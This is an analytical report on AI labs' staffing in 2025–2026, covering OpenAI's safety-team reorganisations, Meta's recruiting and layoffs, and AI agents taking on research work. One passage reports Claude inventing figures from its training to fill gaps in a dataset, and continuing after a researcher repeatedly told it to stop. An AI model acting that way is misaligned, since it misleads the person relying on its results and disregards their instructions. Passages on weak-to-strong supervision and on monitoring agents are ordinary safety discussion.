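The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has disbanded three safety teams: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Preparedness. Critics often treat such closures as proof that OpenAI is doing less safety work, but OpenAI denies disbanding Preparedness, and the team's former head stayed at the company to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

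The article also gave the argument for spreading risk work across engineering teams. Colleagues can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them, whereas specialists who work alongside the engineers can influence a model during development. Many security departments have made this change and considered it an improvement. The drawback is that nobody may have the standing to tell the company to stop.

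Counting safety staff is the most obvious way to test the two positions, but OpenAI would also have to count how much of their time they spend on safety. Suppose a team of 25 full-time safety researchers closes and its members join product teams, where they spend half their time on safety. All 25 still work on safety, but the company has lost the equivalent of 12 or 13 full-time researchers. If 25 colleagues on those teams also start to spend half their time on safety, the total returns to the equivalent of 25.

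The available staff figures can't settle this. OpenAI moved about 25 people from Superalignment and seven from mission alignment, but nobody has published what they did next. Olson's estimate of 200 is eight times Superalignment's size, which suggests that OpenAI has many more safety staff than that team had, but the estimate includes several other kinds of work. OpenAI's job openings give little sign of a hiring drive in this area after the pause, since Safety Systems had only 15 in October. Sutskever, Leike, Brundage and Achiam have all left OpenAI, so whatever survived of their teams' work has continued under other people.

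Computing power is a better measure for research that consists largely of experiments. On this measure, the evidence on Superalignment favours the critics, but it also weakens their link between closing a team and cutting its work. OpenAI had restricted the team's research by leaving it short of computing power well before closing it. In 2026, OpenAI moved more resources into safety within weeks of the reported break-up of the Preparedness team. In both cases, the organisation chart was a poor guide to the resources. OpenAI could provide much better evidence by publishing the share of its computing power that goes to safety each quarter and the number of requests for extra capacity it refuses.

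The number of people working on safety could have stayed the same while the kind of work changed. Superalignment was preparing methods for future systems, while Altman and Brockman wanted to test the models under development. If all 25 researchers had moved to testing, OpenAI could truthfully have reported as many safety staff as before, even though it would have given up on the problem Leike was trying to solve.

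Authority over training and releases is harder to measure, because a safety team may persuade managers to delay something without using a formal power to stop it. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident gives some evidence of how warnings moved through the company. An internal team noticed some of the early signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't understand the importance of those signs. Critics expect this kind of failure when responsibility is spread across a company, but Preparedness still had its own head in May, so having a dedicated team didn't prevent it.

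OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. A record of how often those people stop a run, and how often a senior executive overrules them, would show whether anyone has real authority now that the work is spread out. The Next Web suggested a simpler test for the next dangerous model, which is whether OpenAI announces a pause itself or someone else discovers the problem.

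The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's safety tests had become shorter and less thorough, with fewer resources for reducing risks, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). This is the strongest evidence that some of OpenAI's safety work shrank while the company was reorganising it. The report linked the shorter tests to competition and the rush to release new models. The closure of Superalignment and AGI Readiness is unlikely to be the reason, because testing current models was never the main job of either team.

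Publications can show whether a line of research continued after its team closed. If Superalignment's former members had gone on publishing about how weaker models can control stronger ones, that would support OpenAI's account. A lack of papers would be harder to interpret, because the company might keep useful results secret for security or commercial reasons. Reports by outsiders avoid some of this problem. METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the Hugging Face incident on the same day as OpenAI's. Such reports still depend on what employees are willing to tell investigators, and after the October dismissals, some may decide it is safer to say less.

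## Meta's hiring drive of 2025 and its reversal

OpenAI has lost researchers to rivals' offers as well as to disputes over safety. By mid-August 2025, Meta had hired more than 20 of OpenAI's researchers and engineers, and about 30 people from elsewhere. Meta's latest models had disappointed its executives and had not made a leap that called for more staff.

Those models, released in April 2025, were new versions of Llama, Meta's family of language models. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg then began recruiting researchers himself, by email and WhatsApp, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reported that Meta also divided its existing AI staff on 27 May between a products team and a unit called AGI Foundations, to get new features out faster. AGI Foundations, which worked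 on Llama, lasted about three months.

### The new labs, the freeze and the October cut

In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that labels training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. On 30 June, Mark Zuckerberg put all of Meta's AI work into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang as chief AI officer. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Zuckerberg's memo named 11 recruits from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

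Zuckerberg's stated reason for the hiring was that AI progress was accelerating and superintelligence was "coming into sight". But *Mark Zuckerberg announces his AI ‘superintelligence’ super-group* quotes him as also writing that Meta would start research on its next models "to get to the frontier in the next year or so". Meta was therefore not yet at the frontier, and the progress he was responding to was largely his competitors'.

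In mid-August, Meta froze hiring for the labs and stopped staff from moving between teams, unless Wang approved an exception. A spokesperson called the freeze "basic organizational planning" after the new arrivals. An internal memo, quoted in *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (2025), linked it to the 2026 budget and exempted "business critical roles". Investors were also worried about the cost of AI staff. On 18 August, Morgan Stanley analysts warned that lavish stock awards could either lead to breakthroughs or dilute shareholders' holdings for no clear gain. The freeze had probably begun a few days earlier, so their note probably didn't cause it, but investors' concern about costs may have.

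During the freeze, Meta divided the labs into four groups. Huang, in *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months*, counted how often the company had done this. Two months later, it cut about 600 posts from three of the four:

| Group | August 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab (superintelligence) | New, with many of the star recruits | Spared, and still hiring |
| Fundamental AI Research (FAIR) | Largely unchanged | Cut |
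| AI products | Separate group | Cut |
| AI infrastructure | Separate group | Cut |

"TBD" is short for "to be determined". Wang told staff that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", according to Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025). Axios also reported that Zuckerberg had grown concerned months earlier that the existing AI groups weren't producing breakthroughs.

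Meta therefore cut about 12 AI posts for each person it had recruited by August. The labs had several thousand posts; if the total was 3,000, Meta cut one in five. But Wang expected most of the people affected to find other jobs at Meta, and the company's total staff hardly changed, going from 78,450 at the end of September (Meta, 2025) to 78,865 at the end of December (Meta, 2026).

### What Meta offered

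The best-known pay figures describe offers, which people may have refused or renegotiated:

| Figure | What it refers to | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| "Well into the eight-figure range" | Offers in mid-2025 | Alex Heath, The Verge |
| Up to $100 million | Total pay in some offers that year | The Wall Street Journal |
| Up to $1.5 billion | Possible value of one offer, to Andrew Tulloch | The Wall Street Journal |
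| $14.3 billion | Meta's stake in Scale AI | Widely reported deal |

None of these figures is a confirmed pay package that someone accepted. In the Scale AI deal, Meta bought part of a company, so the price isn't a measure of Wang's pay. The eight-figure and nine-figure accounts could both be right, because $100 million spread over four years is $25 million a year.

In June, Sam Altman said that Meta's $100 million offers had failed to attract OpenAI's talent. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had by then hired four OpenAI researchers. One of them was Shengjia Zhao, according to *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team* (Gurman and Wagner, 2025). The Journal's later report supports Altman's claim about the size of the largest offers, but not his claim that they failed.

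Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, turned down an offer from Meta that could have been worth $1.5 billion, but he had joined the company by October, perhaps on different terms.

Meta's recruits were expensive as a group. In October 2025, the company told investors that pay, "particularly AI talent", would be the second-largest cause of cost growth in 2026, after infrastructure (The Independent, 2025).

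### How one company's offers raise pay at another

OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, compared losing colleagues to someone "breaking into our home". OpenAI said it was adjusting pay and looking for "creative" ways to keep people, Goldman reported.

A company that matches a rival's offers may also have to raise pay for employees who didn't receive one. In a hypothetical example, a company pays 100 researchers $2 million a year each, and a rival offers five of them $10 million. Matching those offers costs an extra $40 million a year. The other 95 researchers now know what a competitor might pay. If the company raises their pay by half to stop them looking, that costs another $95 million a year, more than twice the cost of matching the offers. The rival has the same problem with its existing staff, who may discover that new colleagues earn several times as much.

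Share awards make each move more expensive than the last, because a rival has to replace the unvested shares that a recruit gives up. A researcher with $20 million of unvested stock will want roughly that much before considering any raise. Researchers can also wait for their shares to vest before leaving. To Vima reported that at least three members of AGI Foundations said they were leaving around 15 August 2025, when a batch of Meta's shares vested. Letting new recruits have their first shares sooner makes an offer safer to accept, but it also lets a disappointed recruit leave earlier.

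Meta also used "reverse acquihires", in which a large company hires a startup's leaders without buying the whole business. A startup can lose its founders this way even if it refuses to sell. Scale AI was one case. When Meta was recruiting Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, it offered to buy a stake in the venture firm he ran with Nat Friedman. Friedman now leads Meta's AI products with Wang.

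AI companies were still competing for staff in August 2026, when Luke Metz joined Meta. He had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines and returned earlier that year, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). He stayed at OpenAI for less than eight months the second time.

### Who moved, and how long they stayed

The Journal's count of Meta's recruits in mid-August 2025, from unnamed people familiar with the matter, gives their previous employers:

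| Previous employer | Recruits |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than 20 |
| Google | At least 13 |
| Apple | 3 |
| xAI | 3 |
| Anthropic | 2 |
| All employers | More than 50 |

OpenAI supplied about two-fifths of the recruits and Anthropic very few, which fits SignalFire's finding that engineers tended to move towards Anthropic. But the count includes only people who accepted offers. If Meta made far fewer offers at Anthropic than at OpenAI, Anthropic's staff may have been more willing to leave. Anthropic was also much smaller than Google, so it had fewer people to lose.

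There is much less evidence on how long recruits stayed. Tulloch left after about a year. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported that he had delayed his departure until the company launched Muse, its new family of models and AI assistant, on 8 September. Three or four well-known careers are a poor guide to the other 50, since journalists tend to write about people when they leave. A fair test would measure what share of everyone Meta hired that summer was still there a year later, and compare it with the share for researchers who joined OpenAI or Anthropic at the same time.

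### Safety and fundamental research staff

FAIR, Meta's long-term research group, survived the August reorganisation almost intact but lost posts in October. Wang's argument about faster decisions fits product teams better than a group whose projects are supposed to take years. A simpler explanation is that Meta wanted to spend its money and computing power on the next model.

That October, Meta also told its risk division that it would cut several roles, according to Particle.news' *Meta Cuts 600 Jobs in Superintelligence Lab to Speed Decisions*. The division sits outside the labs, so these cuts were separate from those to AI research. Axios' account of the 600 job cuts covers research, product and infrastructure staff but doesn't mention policy staff.

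In June 2026, Meta hired a group of safety specialists from the startup Virtue AI, including its co-founders Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo. Meta said at the time that its systems had to be reliable because it served billions of people and was building advanced AI agents, according to the Korean news report *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026). Meta was explaining its hiring by the capabilities of its AI, much as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

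Meta was letting the group go by 2 October. A spokesperson attributed this to clashing work styles and told Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, that the labs were still focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk. Song is a well-known Berkeley professor, and a clash between academics and a company in a hurry is easy to believe. But Meta lost these specialists within a month of launching Muse, which was an odd time to part with them if growing capability were driving safety hiring, unless replacements were ready. Meta doesn't appear to have said how many safety staff remain.

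### The cuts of May 2026

Wang had argued for smaller teams in the AI labs. In January 2026, Zuckerberg and his senior executives planned to extend the idea to the whole company. Under Project OT, short for Organisation Transformation, small "talent-dense" groups would oversee AI agents that did much of the daily work. Executives considered cutting many teams by up to 60%, with layoffs in May and another shake-up in November, as Reuters reported in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026).

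On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November cuts, though Meta still laid off 10% of its employees the next day. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, attributed the cancellation to AI agents that fell short. Reuters reported that internal data suggested the agents weren't delivering the expected productivity, but also that employees were in open revolt and some investors doubted that the spending on AI was paying off.

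The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) reported that Meta cut some 8,000 jobs and moved another 7,000 people to different work. Together, these make up the "nearly 20%" of staff that Dunham's *‘We’ve made mistakes’* (2026) described as displaced, though only about half of those displaced lost their jobs. In a memo on 12 June, Zuckerberg acknowledged mistakes in how the company had handled the change, according to The News International's *Mark Zuckerberg addresses more Meta layoff concerns after admitting ‘mistakes’* (2026).

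Meta (2026) reported 75,472 employees at the end of June, but this still included about 8,000 whose jobs it had cut. Without them, the total was around 67,500, down 13% from the 77,986 that Meta (2026) reported for the end of March. That drop is larger than the job cuts, so some of it must come from resignations or unfilled posts.

Severance for the May cut cost $1.18 billion, according to Verdict (2026). That is about $147,500 for each of the 8,000 people laid off. Meta's first offer to Tulloch could have been worth more than the total.

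### Did the small, highly paid team work?

The case for paying a few researchers so much is that they can make very expensive equipment more productive. Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). If one researcher's idea made all that equipment 1% more productive, the gain would be worth about $1.4 billion. This estimate is optimistic because much of the equipment also serves Meta's advertising business. But paying all 50 recruits $100 million each would have totaled $5 billion, about a seventh of Meta's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026.

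Arithmetic also gives Wang's point about conversations some support. The number of possible pairs in a group grows roughly with the square of its size, so cutting 20% of the people removes about 36% of the pairs. But most pairs of people in a large organisation never speak to each other, so a cut speeds up decisions only if it removes people who had to be consulted. Meta had also already disrupted the same teams with four reorganisations in six months.

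A team can also have too many stars. Fortune (2025) cited a 2011 study of Wall Street research teams in which results worsened once a team had too many high performers. The effect was small, and stock analysts can work more independently than people training one large model, so the study is only a mild warning.

Meta roughly met Zuckerberg's target for its models. Muse Wonder came out in the third quarter of 2026, 12 to 15 months after he had set a target of "the next year or so", and in October he told investors it was "our first frontier model" (Meta (2026)). By his description, Meta therefore hired its most expensive researchers before it had a frontier model. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in about six weeks, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). That is weaker evidence of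 the model's quality, because Meta can promote Muse to the 3.64 billion people who use its apps each day.

Tulloch's staying until the launch suggests that at least one expensive recruit mattered to the work. But Meta's quarterly capital spending also rose 80% in a year, from $19.4 billion to $34.9 billion, and a less famous team with the same computers might have done as well. The departures count against the strategy only if they slow the next model, and it is too soon to know whether they will.

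Meta still pays employees in stock. It plans to introduce a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly for employee pay, which would let it keep making large awards without weakening Zuckerberg's control of the company.

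## AI agents as research and engineering staff

Meta's plan to have AI agents do much of its daily work lasted four months. OpenAI had already announced, in late October 2025, internal goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. These goals amount to a timeline for AI to take over part of its researchers' work, although Altman did not say when announcing them how many human posts, if any, either system would replace.

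### The research intern

Altman sounded less confident about the first date than OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman wrote in a post, reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (2025), that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. In the livestream that the post summarised, he called the date "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Pachocki said the company expected to meet both dates, according to The Information.

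On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defined the intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person a few days. The company said it was making strong progress towards the second goal and kept its target date of March 2028.

Under this definition, someone else has to specify the task and direct the work. OpenAI reported that its agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on complex tasks. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An online summary of *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, Will Douglas Heaven's article based on an interview with Pachocki, described the planned intern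 as working independently. That wording may be the journalist's or the summariser's, so it is poor evidence that OpenAI lowered its target. Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had chosen the goal, defined it and then judged its own result. For staffing, the definition is more useful than OpenAI's verdict because it shows which work the company still expects people to do.

### What the companies count

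OpenAI also reported that by mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this equals about one agent running day and night for each person at work. Before June, the agents' total running time was lower than the total human working time.

The figure covers most but not all of the agents' work, and the people it counts include managers and infrastructure staff as well as researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and researchers in the top tenth each used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those amounts come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. The first is a third to a half of the base salary OpenAI advertised for its loss-of-control researcher, and the second is four to six times that salary. OpenAI's actual cost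 is presumably lower, since it runs its own models.

The ratio measures the time agents spend, not what they produce, although it may sound like three additional researchers for every human one, as Jungco (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. An agent that takes six hours on a task a person could do in two adds six hours to the agents' total, three times what the person would have added to the human total. If the next model does the task in one hour, the agents' total falls even though they have become more useful. An agent that spends all night on a failed experiment adds as many hours as one that spends all night on a successful one.

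*When AI builds itself*, which the Anthropic Institute published in June 2026, reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The number of lines per engineer had stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, then began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it. The article's introduction uses a comparison period that runs to 2025, but output was already rising that year, so 2024 is the better baseline.

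Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. The figure also includes code that nobody typed. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. If an engineer went from merging 100 lines a day in 2024 to 800 in 2026, that share would leave up to 160 lines from other sources, more than the engineer's entire daily output in 2024. Engineers probably weren't typing more than they used to. Anthropic says the remainder includes automatically generated code and some code by Claude that its tracking missed.

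The closest thing to a productivity figure comes from a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic research staff. Anthropic asked them how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat smaller, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

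In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. OpenAI's Superalignment team had worked on the same question in 2023. The researchers scored each attempt by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power, or $22.50 an hour.

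In OpenAI's units, the agents worked 100 agent-workdays and the people about ten human workdays. The agents therefore worked about ten times as long and produced about four times the result. Even this comparison slightly overstates what the agents achieved, because people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the winning method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

### Why projects speed up less than coding

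An exact figure for how much faster AI makes coding still wouldn't give the speed-up for a whole project. Engineers also have to agree on what to build, wait for experiments to finish and check the results. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how much this other work matters:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the original time that goes to the work AI makes faster, and *s* is how many times faster that work becomes. For example, if a project takes ten days and six of them are spent coding, *p* is 0.6. If AI makes coding ten times faster, *s* is 10 and the six days shrink to 0.6 of a day. The other four days don't change, so the whole project takes 4.6 days, which is about 2.2 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take four days.

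| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Whole project, if that work goes ten times faster | Whole project, if that work takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times faster | 1.4 times faster |
| 60% | 2.2 times faster | 2.5 times faster |
| 80% | 3.6 times faster | 5 times faster |
| 90% | 5.3 times faster | 10 times faster |

The same formula gives a rough check on the survey. For Anthropic's researchers to produce four times as much, about 83% of their work would have to go ten times faster. If AI sped up a smaller share, either the researchers' estimate was too high or that share went much more than ten times faster. Agents also appear to do more than write code. In OpenAI's data, the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring experiments grew noticeably between January and August 2026.

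Amdahl's law assumes that the remaining work stays the same size, but a large increase in new code can add to it. Jack Clark said on the Odd Lots podcast in June (in The Transcript Desk's edited version) that Anthropic's engineers started pushing eight times as much code through the continuous-integration system that brings their changes into the codebase. The system broke, and human engineers had to work on fixing it. In the ten-day example, one extra day of repairs would reduce the speed-up from 2.2 to 1.8.

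The total load on the system probably rose much more than eightfold, because the published figure is per engineer and Anthropic was also hiring. If the number of engineers quadrupled between the end of 2024 and May 2026, roughly in line with the company's total staff, the volume of code would have risen about 32-fold. Clark explained where the new work came from but did not say how many engineers worked on the repair or for how long.

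Code review was the next bottleneck, since people couldn't read changes as quickly as Claude could write them. Anthropic therefore has a separate Claude reviewer read every change before it enters the codebase. In a test on old code, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The original engineers and their human reviewers had let through all the bugs behind those incidents.

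Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers took these problems to agents instead, and one team stopped its sessions to work on other improvements. The staff who ran the sessions kept their jobs, as far as OpenAI's account shows, but spent less time answering questions.

Agents also do work that a company would otherwise never have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would almost certainly not have assigned anyone to it, so the estimate does not represent salary saved.

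### Directing agents and checking their work

Peter McCrory, who leads Anthropic's economics team, divides a job into deciding what to do, doing it and evaluating the result. So far, AI has mostly taken over the second of these. He noticed this when he asked Claude Opus 4.5 how hiring in different occupations rises and falls with the economy, and how that relates to their exposure to AI. He found he could redirect Claude much as he would a graduate student, but a good student tells the supervisor when data are missing. Claude filled gaps in a dataset with numbers from its training, and kept doing so after McCrory had told it more than once to stop.

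Clark described a safety researcher giving nine Claude agents different subjects to investigate. He said the agents can be very effective with that direction but tend to follow formulaic lines of research without it. The researcher's job becomes like running a small laboratory, and the time needed to check results limits how many agents one person can run. If each of the nine agents delivers one result a day and each result takes an hour to check, the researcher spends nine hours a day checking. A colleague of Clark's made the case for more of this work in a talk called "I Have Locked the Doors and We Are Reading Transcripts".

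OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases of AI research, from choosing projects to communicating findings. The agents did more work in every phase in August than in January, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of their output. People still set priorities and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system.

Anthropic has some evidence that people's advantage over its models in choosing a research direction is shrinking. It deliberately selected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked different models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. Anthropic's best model at the time beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models'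 suggestions only about 20% of the time, so researchers with good judgment were still well worth employing in April.

This helps explain why Anthropic prefers experienced staff. Clark called the company's hiring a barbell, with more senior people at one end and, at the other, people early in their careers who are fluent with AI tools. He said some teams were hiring slightly fewer young people than before. In the company's employment records, juniors fell from 27% of technical hires to 9%, which makes the barbell very uneven and seems a much steeper drop than he described. But Clark could still be right about the number of young people hired, because if Anthropic made three times as many technical hires in the later period, it hired as many juniors as before.

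A junior employee who does get hired may skip the usual apprenticeship. In *The future of the firm*, OpenAI employees Asirvatham and Mokski write that they began managing their own teams at 24, apparently meaning teams of AI agents. They had expected to spend years taking notes and writing memos first. People usually learn to recognise a bad result during those years. If many companies stop hiring beginners, they may later run short of the experienced people they now prefer, because recruiting from rivals doesn't increase the number of experienced people in the industry.

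Staff also ask each other for less help. At OpenAI, posts declined in 2026 in one of the main channels where researchers seek technical support. An Anthropic employee regretted that Claude had replaced small favours between colleagues, and called each replaced favour "a lost bid for human collaboration".

### Altman's slowdown and the plan for 8,000 staff

If agents let each person do more, a company could hire fewer people. At a livestreamed town hall on 26 January 2026, Altman said OpenAI planned to "dramatically slow down" its growth because it expected to do "so much more with fewer people", IT Brief UK reported. OpenAI would "hire more slowly but keep hiring", he said. He did not want to hire aggressively and then have to tell staff that he needed fewer of them because AI could do much of the work.

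In *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Slashing Its Hiring Pace*, Tangermann thought money was a likelier reason for the slowdown. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a quarter and had just decided to put advertisements in ChatGPT, which Altman had once called a last resort. Either reason would lead to slower hiring, so the slowdown alone would not have shown which one was behind it.

Eight weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of 2026, citing two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the plan (relayed in Tetley, 2026, *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*). Most of the new staff would work in product development, engineering, research and sales. The reported aim was to fend off Anthropic and Google. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had taken more office space in San Francisco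 for its growing staff. OpenAI did not immediately comment.

The Information's organisation charts, by Palazzolo and Muppidi (2025), in *OpenAI*, and by Palazzolo (2026), in *OpenAI*, give two more counts:

| Date | OpenAI's staff | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 770 | The Information |
| November 2025 | More than 3,000 | Palazzolo and Muppidi |
| March 2026 | About 4,500 | Financial Times, through Tetley |
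| July 2026 | Roughly 4,500 | Palazzolo |
| End of 2026 | About 8,000 | Plan in the Financial Times, through Tetley |

OpenAI's staff doubled about every 11 months from late 2023 to March 2026, and its plan to grow from 4,500 to 8,000 people by the end of 2026 would continue that rate. The average monthly gain would rise from about 130 people to about 375. The planned growth is slower only than that of the previous winter, when staff may have increased by as much as half in four months, though the November count behind that estimate could have been out of date.

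Altman may have changed his mind because of competition. Card payment data suggested that OpenAI was losing business customers to Anthropic, according to Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026). Alternatively, the newspaper's sources may have described a plan that lacked final approval from OpenAI's leaders. Neither explanation has more support in the public record.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have said since then whether it kept, revised or dropped the plan. Hiring at an even pace under the plan would have brought it to about 5,900 employees by mid-July, but The Information's chart still showed roughly 4,500 then. That is the same number as in March, which could mean OpenAI didn't grow in four months, but the editors may simply not have updated it.

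Other signs suggest that hiring continued. OpenAI's openings rose slightly, from 749 in August to 795 in October. In July it said it would more than triple its Dublin workforce to 350, according to The News International's *OpenAI to expand Dublin workforce threefold as European operations grow* (2026). That would add more than 230 people, a small part of the 3,500 in the plan.

By December, OpenAI had a good reason to reconsider, because its revenue had ended November at a rate of about $50 billion a year, nearly 20% below target (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*). On 3 December its president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo to judge projects by near-term revenue and to plan for six months instead of two years, because "two years is an eternity in AI". He made exceptions for long-term bets such as drug development and for staying at the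 frontier of reasoning models. Press accounts of the memo don't mention headcount.

The shorter planning period could still change who does the work. A manager can start more agents the same day, while a new employee may start two or three quarters after the company decides to create the job, too late to help with a six-month project.

### Why the companies kept hiring

Anthropic, which had not announced a slowdown, had about 5,300 employees by the end of September 2026, even though Claude had been writing most of its code for months.

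The amount of work may have grown faster than each person's output. If AI triples each employee's output but the company wants to do six times as much work, it still needs twice the staff. In OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, chief financial officer Sarah Friar argued that more capable models make more work worth doing, such as fixing a process that used to take too much of a specialist's time. Anthropic says its employees now come up with far more ideas and tools than it can pursue. It also expects that companies of 100 people will increasingly be able to do the work of 1,000. At that ratio, Anthropic's staff could do the work of 53,000 people, so its hiring makes sense only if it has at least that much work to do.

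When security restrictions in August cut the computing power OpenAI used to train Astra, about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models within a week. Frontier companies may find new uses for freed staff time just as readily.

Growing demand explains Anthropic's hiring better than OpenAI's. Anthropic's revenue grew more than 11-fold over 12 months, while its staff grew about 2.7-fold. OpenAI planned to expand while it was losing business customers, which suggests it was hiring to win sales rather than to serve existing demand.

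The companies also needed more people for jobs that agents weren't doing. OpenAI wanted specialists in "technical ambassadorship" to help businesses use its tools, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026*. Sales and customer-adoption jobs made up a large share of both companies' openings. But these jobs can't fully explain the hiring, because OpenAI also planned to hire researchers and engineers, and more than half of the people Anthropic added in a year were technical.

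Agents may also have already replaced some hiring without reducing headcount. If a company hires 600 engineers when it would have hired 1,000 without AI, outsiders can't see the 400 hires that AI replaced. About a third of machine-learning managers at Anthropic said in April that AI had led them to hire less, which suggests that something like this is happening, although a survey can't show how many fewer people they hired.

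Larger reductions could come later, when agents can choose good research questions as well as investigate them. OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher is more than a year away, and safety concerns could delay it. On the day OpenAI announced its research intern, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). Even if AI systems become able to build their successors, Anthropic expects people to shift most of their effort to overseeing and verifying those systems. Some research jobs might then become safety jobs instead of disappearing.

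Technical hiring over the next year or two should help to separate these explanations. If demand has kept hiring high, hiring should slow when sales do. If agents are starting to replace researchers and engineers, a company's technical staff should shrink even while its sales grow. Anthropic is a better test than OpenAI because OpenAI's sales are already below target, so a fall in its technical hiring could result from either weak sales or agents replacing staff.
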